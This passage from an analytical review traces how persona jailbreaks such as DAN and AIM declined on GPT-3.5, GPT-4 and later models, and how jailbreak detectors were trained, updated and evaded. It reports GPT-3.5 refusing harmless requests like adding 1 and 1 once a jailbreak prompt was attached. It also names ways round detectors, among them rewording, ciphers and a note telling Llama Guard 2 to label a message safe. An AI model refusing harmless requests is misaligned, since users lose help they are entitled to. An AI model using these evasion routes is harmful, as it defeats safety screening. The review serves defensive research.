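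A patch for AIM would have that effect, but so would a change that made GPT-4 follow users' instructions less closely, and Chen and colleagues have some evidence of one. When they told GPT-4 to answer the sensitive questions without apologising or mentioning that it was an AI model, it complied 74% of the time in March and 19% in June. This drop may only reflect the stricter refusals, because a model that refuses more will probably apologise more. A separate test with harmless formatting tasks avoids this problem. GPT-4 followed single instructions about as well in June as in March, but its performance fell by 24% when the researchers asked it to remove quotation marks and add a comma to each word at the same time. A persona prompt also gives many instructions at once. If Wei and colleagues are right that such prompts work through their commands, a model that is worse at following several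 commands together should be harder to jailbreak, whichever character the prompt names.

GPT-4's score on one instruction, to answer yes or no in square brackets, fell from 99.5% to 0.5%. This drop deserves less weight than some other results in this part of the paper, because the June version did put its answers in brackets and was marked wrong only for capitalising the first letter.

There is further evidence against a patch for AIM in particular. OpenAI dated the June versions of both models the same day, and GPT-3.5 still answered 96% of the questions with AIM. If the company had prepared training examples to block the most popular jailbreak on the web, it would have had good reason to use them on both models. It may have had reasons not to, or it may have relied on filters on the ChatGPT website, which this test of the underlying models would miss.

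The other observation comes from a model that does seem to recognise AIM. *JailbreakRadar* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama 3.1, an open model that Meta released in 2024, on 160 forbidden questions. The model answered 39% of them when asked plainly and none with AIM. Chu and colleagues suggest that strongly safety-trained models have probably learned to detect and reject fixed prompts of this kind, so that the jailbreak itself becomes a reason to refuse. June's GPT-4, by contrast, was still six times as likely to answer a question with AIM as without it.

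A general tightening, along with some loss of obedience to long lists of commands, is enough to explain all the GPT-4 figures, though a narrow patch for AIM could also have contributed.

### The missing column

Even if OpenAI did patch AIM, the test would not show how well the patch protected against other characters. Chen and colleagues measured only the denominator of the patch-transfer fraction, which is the fall in AIM's own success (0.78 − 0.31 = 0.47). They did not test an unseen character, which the numerator requires.

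The researchers could have tested for transfer by writing a new persona prompt, keeping it off the internet, and running it on both versions of GPT-4 with the same 100 questions. UCAR or RayX would not have worked, because OpenAI could have seen them before June. Suppose the new prompt scored 78% in March, as AIM did, and 70% in June. Transfer, the new prompt's drop divided by AIM's, would be 0.08 / 0.47, or about 0.17. That result would have ruled out a general tightening as the main cause of AIM's drop, since a tightening should have lowered the new prompt's score much more. It would also have been good evidence that OpenAI had patched AIM and that the patch barely affected other personas.

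If the new prompt had instead fallen to 31%, transfer would be 1, but the result would be harder to interpret because a patch that generalised perfectly and a general tightening with no patch would both produce it. Adding harmless requests, such as asking AIM for a joke, would help to distinguish them.

Chen and colleagues published their prompts and all the replies, so anyone can check my assumption above that AIM never turned an answer into a refusal. However, the saved replies cannot show how the March version would have responded to a prompt that nobody sent it.

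### Repeated tests in 2024

In *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs*, an earlier version of *JailbreakRadar*, Chu, Liu and colleagues (2024) tracked AIM more closely than a single before-and-after test would, re-running a set of attacks on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 every two weeks. Their human-written attacks were AIM, Devmode v2 and Devmoderanti, the three prompts with the most votes on Jailbreak Chat. DAN was not included. Only AIM is a character like DAN, since the other two are, judging by their names, versions of Developer Mode.

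On 16 February, every attack but one became less effective on GPT-3.5, and the human-written prompts largely stopped working. AIM had been public for eleven months by then.

The date of the fall is weak evidence of when OpenAI built the defence. Developers who request "GPT-3.5" without specifying a version get whichever snapshot OpenAI has made the default. On 16 February the default changed from the June 2023 snapshot to one from January 2024, skipping the November version, so Chu and colleagues saw more than seven months of changes take effect in a single day. The November update probably caused some or all of the fall.

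GPT-4's default remained the June 2023 snapshot, and its results were steadier. Only Devmode v2 and a Base64 attack became less successful, and only slightly. Chu and colleagues attribute such changes to small unannounced updates, though randomness in the replies could also contribute. GPT-4 still works as a control. The success of old persona prompts hardly changed over the weeks while the version stayed the same, which makes it more likely that the sharp changes elsewhere came from new model versions.

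Joining these results to the 2023 ones in a single graph would be a mistake because the question sets differ. With AIM, Chu and colleagues got the June version of GPT-4 to answer 62% of their questions, double the 31% that Chen and colleagues found. But Chu's set included many requests that GPT-4 would answer anyway, and its baseline rate was 38% instead of 5%. AIM raised the answer rate by almost the same amount in both studies, 24 points in Chu's and 26 in Chen's.

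All three human-written prompts existed before February 2024, so their joint decline can't show whether the update protected against unseen characters. Two of the other attacks are slightly better tests of this. One, which Chu and colleagues call MasterKey, was AIM rewritten with another research team's template. It was presumably among the attacks that declined on GPT-3.5, and if so, the new version gave at least some protection against a reworded AIM. This is only mild evidence against the wording-bound account, because the published trends don't show how far MasterKey fell.

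The results for GPTFuzz suggest the opposite. It takes human-written jailbreak prompts and alters them at random, keeping the changes that work, and it stayed relatively stable on GPT-3.5 while the unaltered prompts failed. Reworded prompts therefore seem to have worked where the originals did not, as the wording-bound account predicts. But the comparison favours GPTFuzz, because Chu and colleagues allowed it up to 50 modifications for each question and, as with the rewordings of DAN, only one had to succeed, while AIM had a single fixed text.

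## The November 2023 update to GPT-3.5

The change of default snapshot in February 2024 did not show which update to GPT-3.5 had weakened AIM. Shen and colleagues narrowed this down by running one large set of jailbreaks on three snapshots from 2023. The prompts worked about as well on the June snapshot as on the March one, but most failed on the November one. This is the best-measured patch of the DAN era, and two signs suggest that it worked by recognising text.

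### 184 prompts on three snapshots

The researchers started from 13 uses that OpenAI's policy forbids, such as fraud, malware and hate speech. GPT-4 wrote 30 questions for each use, and the researchers checked them for relevance. They took five prompts from each of the eleven largest families: the earliest, the latest, the one most similar to the rest, and two picked at random. They asked each model all 390 questions five times with each of these 55 prompts, for a total of 107,250 attempts per model. They also tested 129 prompts from the smaller families.

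Another language model, ChatGLM, labeled each reply by whether it answered the question. Its labels matched the researchers' own on 89.8% of a sample of 400 replies. With that error rate, a difference of one or two percentage points between snapshots means little.

| Snapshot | Plain question | Large families, average | Large families, best prompt | Small families, average | Small families, best prompt |
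|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2023 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% | 64.4% | 100% |
| 13 June 2023 | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% | 61.4% | 100% |
| 6 November 2023 | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% | 16.2% | 86.7% |

In November, 39 of the 55 large-family prompts scored below 10%. The best of them was only six points better than asking plainly.

A general increase in refusals can't explain this, because the baseline rate moved by less than a point. When AIM became less effective on GPT-4 in June, GPT-4 was also answering fewer plain questions. AIM's decline on GPT-4 might also have come from the model getting worse at following instructions, but OpenAI advertised the November version of GPT-3.5 as better at following them, with a 38% improvement on its internal tests of formatting tasks. If Wei and colleagues are right that persona prompts work through their commands, this should have made the model easier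 to jailbreak. OpenAI's summary of the new version also mentions a longer context window and new features for programmers, but no defence against jailbreaks.

### Two other tests of the same snapshots

*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) compared the June and November versions with different questions and a different judge. It used 400 harmful text requests, hand-written jailbreaks from Shen and colleagues' collection, and several automated attacks.

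| Attack on GPT-3.5 | June 2023 | November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 21.3% | 33.0% |
| Hand-written jailbreaks | 24.5% | 2.8% |
| Prompts that a language model wrote while attacking GPT-4 | 62.3% | 47.5% |
| Nonsense strings found by automated search on open models | 38.9% | 42.5% |

The success rate of the hand-written prompts fell by 89%. The rate for the machine-written ones fell by 24%, and the nonsense strings worked slightly more often than before. Plain requests also succeeded more often, although the rate for copyrighted text fell from 9% to zero. OpenAI's November update mainly stopped prompts of the kind that people had been sharing, and did not make GPT-3.5 harder to misuse in general.

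The drop looks much smaller in Takemoto's *All in How You Ask for It* (2024), where hand-written jailbreaks got answers to 77.2% of Shen and colleagues' questions in March, 66.1% in June and 51.3% in November.

One likely reason is how he counted successes. He tried 24 prompts on each question and recorded a success if any of them worked. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) calls this "best-of-K" scoring, which keeps the best result from up to K replies, and distinguishes it from "one-shot" scoring, which uses a single reply. Best-of-K scoring can hide most of a patch's effect. If each prompt's chance of success on a question fell from 68.5% to 10%, and the 24 attempts were independent, the chance that at least one works would fall only from nearly 100% to 92%.

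The counting rule can't be the whole explanation, because it should also have pushed Takemoto's March figure close to 100%. In Shen and colleagues' test, a single prompt reached 99.8% on that snapshot. Takemoto used GPT-3.5 instead of ChatGLM as his judge, and GPT-3.5 may have been stricter. His prompts also came from eight families, not eleven, and may have been weaker. Either difference would lower the March figure and so limit how far it could drop.

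### The missing trace of the spring patches

Users had been reporting patches since the winter, yet between March and June the large families lost only 1.4 points. Completely blocking just one of the 55 prompts would have lowered the average by about that much. The small families lost 3.0 points, though a campaign against popular prompts should have hurt the large families more. Five prompts scored above 95% on the March versions of both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the earliest had been online for over 240 days.

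Takemoto's figures do show a loss of about 43 questions out of 390 by June, probably too many to be chance. A stricter judge might have detected replies becoming less useful while ChatGLM still counted them as answers. But even in his figures, the hand-written prompts kept most of their successes.

Some of the reported patches came too early for this comparison, because anything OpenAI had trained into the model by February would already be in the March snapshot. The ban that Liu and colleagues suspected had caused DAN 5.0's low score probably came too early as well, since they probably tested the March version too.

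Other patches may never have reached the snapshots, because OpenAI could have added filters only to the ChatGPT website. Researchers reach the snapshots through OpenAI's programming interface (API), and Mazeika and colleagues say that, to the best of their knowledge, it applied no filters.

Shen and colleagues tested such a filter by passing GPT-3.5's replies through OpenAI's moderation endpoint, a classifier that flags text in categories such as violence and hate. It lowered the average ASR of the large families by only 9.1 points, but that of the best prompt by 43.1 points. If the website screened replies in a similar way, users could have seen a favourite prompt start failing on some topics while the model stayed the same. OpenAI has not said what the website ran at the time, so this is a guess.

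Votes on Jailbreak Chat offer one hint that the website and the API behaved alike for at least some prompts. Visitors could change their votes at any time, according to *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025). On 9 June 2023, four days before the June snapshot, the site's most popular prompt was a version of Developer Mode. Wei and colleagues, testing GPT-3.5 Turbo that year, found that the same prompt got harmful answers to 78% of their 32 requests. However, few people return to withdraw a vote, so a prompt could stay at the top for some time after it stopped working.

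### Refusing to add 1 and 1

In November, GPT-3.5 answered 41.6% of the questions when Shen and colleagues asked them plainly, but 10.3% when they attached a large-family prompt. For nearly a third of the questions, the jailbreak prevented an answer that the user could have gotten without it.

Before the update, jailbreaks had sometimes made GPT-3.5 answer fewer questions. In March, it answered 96.7% of questions about political lobbying when asked plainly and 89.6% with a jailbreak. The researchers attributed such cases mostly to badly written prompts. One persona declined to write campaign emails because the prompt had given it a different job. But a few badly written personas can't explain a 31-point gap across the whole question set.

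Shen and colleagues then attached the prompts that had stopped working to harmless questions, such as the sum of 1 and 1, and the November version refused those too. This was new behaviour for GPT-3.5, at least with the best-known prompts. Earlier in 2023, Wei and colleagues had tried AIM, two Developer Mode prompts and Evil Confidant on GPT-3.5 Turbo, and it answered a harmless control request with each of them.

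A model that judged requests should still answer a sum, so these refusals are strong evidence against a request-based patch. They also don't fit the simplest character-bound patch, because if OpenAI had taught the model that DAN refuses harmful requests, it should still answer a sum as DAN. The refusals make sense if the jailbreak prompt itself triggers them, whatever question comes with it.

Shen and colleagues hypothesise that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard against jailbreaks. They do not say whether they mean a filter or a change to the model's training, and either could have caused the refusals. Takemoto notes that developers could easily block hand-written prompts with a blacklist, because there are only so many of them. However, Mazeika and colleagues believed that the API had no filter.

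Training GPT-3.5 to refuse could also explain the November refusals. Training probably explains why Llama 3.1 answered none of Chu and colleagues' questions when the AIM prompt was attached.

The November results are evidence about what safety training teaches, and so about the character-bound account, only if OpenAI retrained the model. If the safeguard was a separate program, they show how well OpenAI could detect jailbreak prompts, but not how refusal is tied to the assistant character.

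### What rewording did

Light rewording raised the best prompt's success rate on the November version from 47.7% to as much as 85.7%, and the average for the large families from 10.3% to as much as 38.8%.

The rewording kept the same character, so this result belongs in the two-by-two table's cell for a known character in new words. There, the patch should have held if it was bound to the character and failed if it was bound to the wording. For the best prompt, it clearly failed. The result also counts against the idea that GPT-3.5 had learned never to play such characters. That rule would explain a refusal to add 1 and 1 in character, but a model following it would also refuse the reworded prompt, which asks it to play the same character.

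The average is less clear-cut. Suppose that the reworded prompts would have done as well in June as the originals did. Patch transfer from the old wordings to the new ones would then be

(0.671 − 0.388) / (0.671 − 0.103) = 0.283 / 0.568 ≈ 0.50

This is midway between the 0 that the wording-bound account predicts for new wording and the 1 that the character-bound account predicts. But the 0 was for a thorough rewrite. Light rewording leaves most of the text unchanged, so a safeguard that recognises text should still catch many of the reworded prompts. It is much harder to explain why a safeguard tied to the character would lose half its effect when the character had not changed. The evidence favours the wording-bound account but does not show that only wording mattered.

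Rewording did not make the typical old prompt useful again, because the average, at 38.8%, was still slightly below the rate for plain questions. But users share the versions that work, so the best prompt is a better guide to what they could have found.

| | Same wording | New wording |
|---|---|---|
| **Same character** | Average fell from 68.5% to 10.3% | After rewording, the average rose to at most 38.8% and the best prompt to 85.7% |
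| **New character** | Not tested | Average for the small families fell from 64.4% to 16.2% |

The empty cell, for old wording with a new character, would also test the wording-bound account. If the patch blocked prompts by their wording, DAN's old paragraphs should have stayed blocked with a new character in them. The large families contain prompts like that, but Shen and colleagues report the November results for all the large families together. The small families fit the bottom right cell only roughly, because their text differs from that of the large families but some of their prompts may use familiar characters.

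### From the large families to the small ones

If OpenAI built its safeguard from the popular prompts, the small families can stand in for unseen ones. Patch transfer between March and November is then

(0.644 − 0.162) / (0.685 − 0.103) = 0.482 / 0.582 ≈ 0.83

Starting from June instead of March gives 0.80. A patch for the well-known prompts appears to have given more than four fifths as much protection against obscure prompts with different text, which would count against the wording-bound account.

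The figure is only suggestive, because nobody outside OpenAI knows which prompts the company had seen. The small families were obscure, but most of their sources were not secret, so OpenAI could have collected the prompts too. If it did, the fall in the small families was a direct effect of the patch and is not evidence of transfer.

The large families are an equally imperfect sample of patched prompts. The five prompts tested from each family included the newest, which in five of the eleven families was posted between 15 November and 18 December 2023, after the snapshot's date. OpenAI can't have copied those posts into its training data, although earlier copies may have existed. An average for these five newest prompts alone would test transfer better than the comparison between large and small families, but the published results do not separate them.

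Mazeika and colleagues' machine-written prompts are the clearest case of text that OpenAI had not seen, because the researchers generated them for their own study. The success rate of these prompts fell by 14.8 points, against 21.7 for the hand-written jailbreaks, which would make transfer 0.68. That ratio overstates how well the patch transferred, because the machine-written prompts started from a success rate two and a half times as high. Relative to the starting rates, the drop was 24% for the machine-written prompts and 89% for the hand-written ones. The machine-written prompts are not persona prompts like DAN, so they show the limits of the safeguard but not how it would treat a new character.

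The patch's high transfer to the small families seems to conflict with the success of light rewording, because a patch that worked on unfamiliar prompts should also have withstood small edits to familiar ones. The simplest explanation is that OpenAI had also seen many of the small-family prompts. Alternatively, the safeguard may have learned features that many jailbreaks share, such as long lists of orders never to refuse. It could then catch a new prompt written in the usual style but miss an old one after an edit that disturbed those features. The published results don't show which explanation is correct.

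In March, 50 of the 129 small-family prompts had an ASR above 80%. In November three did, two from Discord and one from the website FlowGPT. The two from Discord may have survived because members there had kept them private and OpenAI had never seen them. But Discord had supplied half of the best small-family prompts in March, so finding two of the three survivors there is about what chance would produce.

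## Detectors trained on early jailbreaks and tested on later ones

OpenAI has not disclosed which prompts it used to build its November 2023 safeguard, so outsiders can't tell which of the prompts the safeguard stopped were new to it. Researchers can avoid this problem by training their own detector. A detector is a separate classifier that scores how much a prompt resembles a jailbreak, and the operator blocks prompts that score above a threshold. Because the researchers choose the training examples and know roughly when each one appeared, they can test the detector on later prompts.

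Detector tests can also rule out a general change in strictness as the explanation for a result. GPT-4 answered fewer questions with AIM in June 2023, but it was also refusing more questions of every kind. Researchers can set a detector's threshold so that it flags a fixed share of ordinary prompts (the false-alarm rate), then count how many jailbreaks it misses. If it misses more of the later jailbreaks, greater leniency can't be the reason.

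### One month of training, nine months of testing

*JailbreaksOverTime* applied this method to 3,900 jailbreaks, many of them persona prompts, and 19,650 ordinary queries, all from February to December 2023. About 900 of the jailbreaks came from the survey by Shen and colleagues. The *JailbreaksOverTime* researchers relabelled the survey's prompts by hand, because many of its "jailbreaks" were stories written for a single purpose.

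The other 3,000 came from Jailbreak Chat. The researchers extracted 76 usable prompts from 188 archived copies of the site and drew ten jailbreaks for each day. Roughly half the draws imitated novices, who tend to pick the prompts with the most votes, and the rest imitated experienced users, who tend to pick those gaining votes fastest. The researchers added a different harmful request to each jailbreak that lacked one, so that the detector could not succeed by memorising requests. The ordinary queries came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.

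The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, on the first month of data and then left it unchanged. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, it missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% after nine months. Over the whole period it missed about 4% on average, plus or minus about two percentage points across ten repeats of the training, so the size of the decline is less certain than its direction.

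On the same data, PromptGuard, a ready-made detector from Meta, missed 13.1% of the jailbreaks at a 1% false-alarm rate, compared with 2.0% for the detector trained on one month of prompts from the same websites. That month of training evidently helped more than Meta's general training.

### How a detector can label its own training data

Having people label every new prompt would keep a detector up to date, but the cost would be prohibitive. The researchers tried self-labelling instead:

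1. People label all the prompts from the first month, and the researchers train a detector on them.
2. The detector labels the next week's prompts.
3. The researchers add those prompts to the training set, treating the detector's labels as correct, and train a new detector on everything collected so far.
4. The new detector labels the following week's prompts, and the cycle repeats.

Weekly retraining on the detector's own labels cut misses from about 4% to 0.3% at a 0.1% false-alarm rate. Retraining on human labels did no better. Using the detector's own labels works because jailbreaks changed slowly. If a new DAN variant keeps half of an old prompt's paragraphs, the current detector recognises the old half and labels the whole prompt a jailbreak. After retraining, the detector has also been trained on the new half, so it can catch a later variant that keeps only the new half.

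A detector that labels its own training data needs a good initial set of human labels, and it must retrain often enough for its own labels to stay accurate. When the researchers began with one week of human labels instead of a month, weekly self-labelling still missed 2.7% of jailbreaks at a 0.3% false-alarm rate. Monthly self-labelling missed 4.4%, hardly better than the 4.5% for a detector that they never retrained. Monthly retraining on human labels missed only 0.2%. To save money, the researchers also tried retraining only on the half of the data that the detector was least sure about, but this did slightly worse than no retraining.

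The method fails on wholly new attacks. The researchers combined 50 harmful requests with attacks generated by two automated tools, GCG and AutoDAN, neither of which had been used to make anything in the dataset. The self-trained detector caught 12% of the GCG prompts and 9% of the AutoDAN prompts. Under self-labelling, the prompts it missed would enter the training set as harmless, so the next detector would learn to let such attacks through. The researchers did not test this, but it follows from the procedure.

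Their remedy, active monitoring, judges a prompt by whether it makes a model comply, not by its wording or the character it names. If a chatbot's reply to a prompt is harmful, a language model separates the harmful request from the text around it. The system then puts ten other harmful requests into the same text and sends each to a model. If the replies cover at least five kinds of harm, the text counts as a jailbreak. Active monitoring caught 59% of the GCG prompts and 40% of the AutoDAN prompts. On the 2023 jailbreaks it did worse than the self-trained detector, missing 4.1% of the successful ones at a 1% false-alarm rate.

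### How new the later prompts were

The unchanged detector's misses rose more than twentyfold, so people's later prompts had changed in ways that made some of them harder for it to detect. But it still caught 94.5% of jailbreaks at the end, despite being trained on none written after the first month, so most later prompts must still have resembled early ones.

The second reading is partly a result of how the researchers built the dataset. Three quarters of the jailbreaks are repeated draws from the same 76 prompts, and a prompt that was popular in the first month could keep turning up for the rest of the year with a different request attached. The 5.5% is therefore an average over prompts the detector had trained on and new ones. If half the last month's jailbreaks were old prompts and the detector caught all of them, it must have missed 11% of the new ones. The published results don't give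 the real split.

Even so, some of the resemblance is real. The researchers identified about a quarter of the jailbreaks they kept from Shen and colleagues' survey by a few stock phrases, such as one asking the chatbot to confirm that it has understood. Users who invented new characters often reused these phrases.

The detector's 94.5% is also a favourable figure because users in 2023 were rewriting prompts to get past ChatGPT, not this detector. If they had been targeting the detector, they would have kept and shared the one rewording in eighteen that got through, as they did with each new DAN.

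*JailbreaksOverTime* does not sort prompts by character, so it can't show whether a new character in old text did better than an old character in new text. It also couldn't have tested the request-based account, because the dataset counts a harmful request without a jailbreak as an ordinary query. The researchers in effect trained the detector to disregard the request. The detector missed about nine in ten GCG and AutoDAN prompts although they contained plainly harmful requests, which confirms that it disregarded the requests.

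The detector may also have learned too broad a rule. The researchers discarded the survey's ordinary prompts because most came from forums devoted to role play and world-building. If few of the remaining queries asked for a character, the detector could have treated any elaborate role play as a jailbreak and still had a low false-alarm rate. GPT-3.5's refusal to add 1 and 1 in November 2023 was a similar mistake.

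### A thousand imitations of one example

Self-labelling needs a steady flow of new prompts, whereas Peng and colleagues worked from as little as one example of each attack. They gave a language model the example and a different harmful request. The model summarised how the example worked, then wrote a new prompt that used the same approach. The researchers fine-tuned Llama Guard 2, an open detector, on these new prompts and then reset its threshold so that it would refuse harmless queries as often as before.

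Much of the protection came from the imitations. Attacks succeeded 12% of the time on average when the detector was trained only on copies of the original examples, and 1.3% of the time when it was trained on the full set of imitations. The quality of the model that wrote the imitations mattered less. Attacks succeeded about 40% less often with imitations from the strongest model than with those from the weakest.

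Success fell by 99.6% for familiar attacks and 93.6% for altered ones, leaving the familiar attacks with 0.4% of their original success and the altered ones with 6.4%, sixteen times as much. The alterations were often large. One strategy hid requests in a simple cipher or in number codes, and its altered version used Morse code. Another placed requests inside a table or a computer program to be completed, and its altered version used an unfinished paragraph. The detector had seen neither change in training.

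The researchers gave the same examples and imitations to four other defences, and some carried over to unfamiliar attacks better than others. For the text-matching defence, a language model had up to five tries per attack to write a search pattern that matched the attack but no harmless queries. The system then blocked any prompt that matched any of the patterns. This is very close to the patch that the wording-bound account describes. With one example per strategy, it reduced the success of familiar attacks more than fifteenfold, but it carried over to unfamiliar ones less well than the fine-tuned detector did. How well a patch carries over therefore depends on how the developer uses the examples as well as on the examples themselves.

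One defence relied on the chatbot itself instead of a filter. For each known attack, a language model wrote a short reminder of the chatbot's principles, and the system attached the reminder to similar prompts. This defence was much weaker overall than the fine-tuned detector. However, it sometimes did better on altered attacks than on familiar ones, so a patch does not always become less effective as attacks differ more from the original.

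Of the six strategies, Skeleton Key is the closest to a persona prompt. It tells the model to change its behaviour and to add a warning to harmful answers instead of refusing. The altered version also tells the model to begin with a set phrase, as DAN prompts often do. But Skeleton Key has no character that could be swapped for another, so these results are only indirect evidence about new characters.

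### Leaving role play out of the training data

Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues (2025) ran a more direct test in *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks*. They combined the 1,405 jailbreaks of Shen and colleagues with the 78 of Liu and colleagues and sorted them by technique. For each technique, they fine-tuned a small language model called BERT on data that excluded it, then tested the model on the technique they had left out.

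| Technique left out of training | Share caught |
|---|---|
| Playing a character | 96% |
| Acting as a superior model | 100% |
| Claiming special access to the system | 100% |
| Simulating a jailbroken model | 96% |
| Appealing to ethics | 92% |

When the training data included every technique, the same kind of classifier caught 98.3% of jailbreaks on average. Removing all the character prompts from the training data lowered that rate by only about two percentage points. The ordinary prompts in this test were the forum prompts that *JailbreaksOverTime* discarded, so they presumably included plenty of harmless role play. A classifier that flagged every character would have raised many false alarms, but this one was 99% accurate.

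This result is weaker evidence that a patch can reach unseen characters than it looks, because the techniques were imperfectly separated. People labelled only a small part of the collection, and classifiers that were a little over 80% accurate labelled the rest, so some character prompts probably stayed in the training data. The other techniques also overlap with role play. A prompt that introduces a superior model usually gives it a name and a personality, and Hawkins and colleagues attribute the perfect scores for two techniques to similar prompts in the training data. The result shows that a classifier can catch prompts labelled as character play after training on prompts that are often very similar.

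The most common words in the jailbreaks suggest what the classifier may have relied on. They include "DAN" and "character", but also "OpenAI", "ethical" and "guidelines". Hawkins and colleagues note that ordinary prompts also mention ChatGPT, while jailbreaks tend to name OpenAI, perhaps because they discuss the policy the model is meant to ignore. Someone writing a persona prompt can easily change the name and biography, but still has to tell the model that its rules no longer apply. If detectors react to that instruction, changing the character will do little to hide a jailbreak that keeps the usual commands. A persona prompt that freed the character from the rules in a less familiar way would be a harder test, but Hawkins and colleagues did not test such prompts separately.

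### Detectors that adapt, in 2025 and 2026

*AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) also learns from a few examples but automates more of the process. As evidence that a fixed detector is not enough, it reports that Llama Guard, which screens prompts for many chatbots, caught 72% of 100 unsafe requests in plain language, 50% of the same requests inside a template that introduces an AI called SmartGPT, and 12% in Base64. The SmartGPT template also breaks the request into fragments for the character to join, so the fragments may explain more of the 22-point drop than the character does.

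Their own detector measures how far a prompt is from its training data and updates itself on prompts that are too far away. It typically needed two small updates to reach its best performance against a new attack, while Llama Guard needed four. Because the detector updates on unfamiliar prompts, it can learn from a wholly new attack that self-labelling might treat as harmless.

In 2026, the Chinese security company Sangfor still had to train its jailbreak detector to handle role play. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that has updated the detector since April. Role-play framing was one of three new jailbreak techniques the detector had to learn, alongside requests in classical Chinese and requests disguised as mathematics. Staff supply a description of the technique and at least 30 examples. A language model derives rewriting rules from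 them, applies the rules to harmful and harmless requests across ten categories of harm, and produces about 4,000 training examples.

The harmless half of this set addresses the problem of the 1 and 1. Most of it is ordinary safe requests written in the form of the new attack, so the detector has to learn not to block a request for its form alone. An update takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of staff work, compared with 40 to 90 hours of work under the old process. In two months, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats without staff taking over. This is good evidence that defenders can catch up quickly with a new kind of role play, but the need for a special update is also evidence that earlier training had not covered it.

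Recognising that an attack is new remains difficult. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (Qian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) held out each of eleven attack methods in turn, including human-written prompts. Its monitor compares a stream of recent attacks with every known method and raises an alarm if none fits. In the main test, one version detected 46% of the unseen methods and another 65%, and the methods closest to a known one were the hardest to detect (the correlation was 0.98). A renamed DAN would probably raise no alarm, which matters little if the jailbreak detector already blocks it. But a variant could be close enough to old prompts to avoid the alarm and different enough to get past the detector.

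Adapting to one attack can also weaken a detector against others. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, studied detectors that read a chatbot's internal activations. One of them, MTK, compares a prompt's activations with those of 1,600 reference prompts, half of them harmful. The researchers replaced 200 of the harmful references with examples of an attack that adds a machine-made string to a template. On Llama 3, detection of that attack rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average detection of eleven other kinds of jailbreak fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. With detection rates in place of attack success, patch transfer to the other kinds is

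(0.727 − 0.785) / (1.000 − 0.002) ≈ −0.06

So the patch slightly reduced protection elsewhere. On Mistral, another open model, the same change cut average detection of the other kinds from 47.2% to 9.5% without improving detection of the attack it targeted. A patch for one persona prompt could in principle similarly reduce detection of other attacks, although these experiments did not include one.

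### What a detector can show about a chatbot

A detector has no assistant character to displace, so its results can't test the character-bound account, but they do show how much a defender could learn from the text of old prompts. When a small classifier trained on one month of examples catches most of the jailbreaks from the following nine months, the later prompts must share features with the earlier ones. A chatbot could learn those features from the same examples, but whether it does depends on its training, which must also keep it willing to follow instructions and play harmless characters. A detector doesn't have to do either, so its performance is better evidence of what a patch could achieve than of what OpenAI's patches did achieve.

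A detector's failure also does not imply that a chatbot would fail. The detector in *JailbreaksOverTime* had learned to let through harmful requests that came without a jailbreak, whereas a chatbot's safety training teaches it to refuse them. A chatbot might therefore refuse a new attack because of the request inside it. Conversely, a detector can recognize and block a persona prompt that would have stopped the chatbot from refusing.

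The distinction is less sharp when the detector is a language model. Peng and colleagues found that Llama Guard 2 stopped every attempt at one of their attacks, which fills the prompt with examples of a chatbot misbehaving. They got past it by adding a note to each message saying that the message was safe and instructing the detector to label it that way. Wei and colleagues explain that persona prompts work by giving commands to a model trained to obey, and this explanation can evidently apply to a detector as well.

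Detectors like MTK give more direct evidence about the chatbot, because they read its activations. Tehabsim and colleagues did not take MTK's harmful references from the jailbreaks they tested it on. With its threshold set on real users' prompts to give 5% false alarms, MTK caught 94% to 96% of human-written jailbreaks from the web on three chatbots, and 73% on a fourth. This fits the finding of Chua and colleagues that DAN prompts suppress a model's refusal signal but leave its harmfulness signal intact. The support is weaker than it looks, though, because MTK responds to activations that are unusual for ordinary prompts, whether or not they indicate harm. It may have caught these jailbreaks only because a long set of orders to become an amoral chatbot is unusual.

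Tests of chatbots are ambiguous in a similar way. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) takes all its attacks from published research, practitioners' reports and community submissions, so developers may already have trained their models on them. It warns of "benchmark overfitting", in which developers optimise for a known set of attacks without making their systems more robust. A chatbot that refuses every persona prompt in the set may have learned to judge requests, or to recognise those prompts as a detector would.

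## Old and new persona prompts on the models of 2025 and 2026

DAN has almost stopped working on the large commercial models tested recently. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) sent 7,826 harmful requests to two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, using each of six fixed templates. One template was a DAN-style role play, and the others included Base64, simple ciphers and a request for a Wikipedia article. An attempt counted as a success only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, rated the reply harmful. Across all six templates, 80 of 46,956 attempts succeeded on Opus 4.8 (0.17%) and 17 succeeded on Fable 5 (0.04%).

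Franco pooled the six templates and did not report a separate rate for DAN, but the pooled results give an upper limit. Each template accounts for 7,826 attempts, so if every success had come from the DAN template, its rate would be only 1.0% on Opus 4.8 and 0.2% on Fable 5. In March 2023, GPT-4 answered 78% of a different set of questions when given the AIM prompt.

The true rates could be somewhat higher, because the judges saw only replies that a preliminary scorer had flagged. The study also has no baseline rate, so it can't show whether a DAN prompt now makes a model refuse requests it would otherwise answer, as happened with GPT-3.5 in November 2023.

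Filters may account for some of Fable 5's resistance. Anthropic launched the model with separate classifiers that detect and block dangerous cybersecurity uses. When Franco tried two other kinds of attack, Fable 5 returned an empty reply to 44% of prompts, compared with 9% for Opus 4.8. Either a filter or the model could have produced those empty replies.

### What developers and other testers report

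OpenAI's published scores don't single out DAN either. The company has long tested its models on prompts from human red-teamers and on StrongREJECT, an academic benchmark of forbidden questions and known jailbreak techniques. OpenAI's StrongREJECT score counts only the most successful 10% of techniques for each question. Promptfoo's *GPT-5.2 Initial Trust and Safety Assessment* quotes a score of 0.878 for GPT-5.2 Instant from OpenAI's system card (the safety document that accompanies a release), so about 12% of the replies to those techniques were unsafe. DAN is among the benchmark's techniques, but the score could be the same whether DAN succeeded rarely or never.

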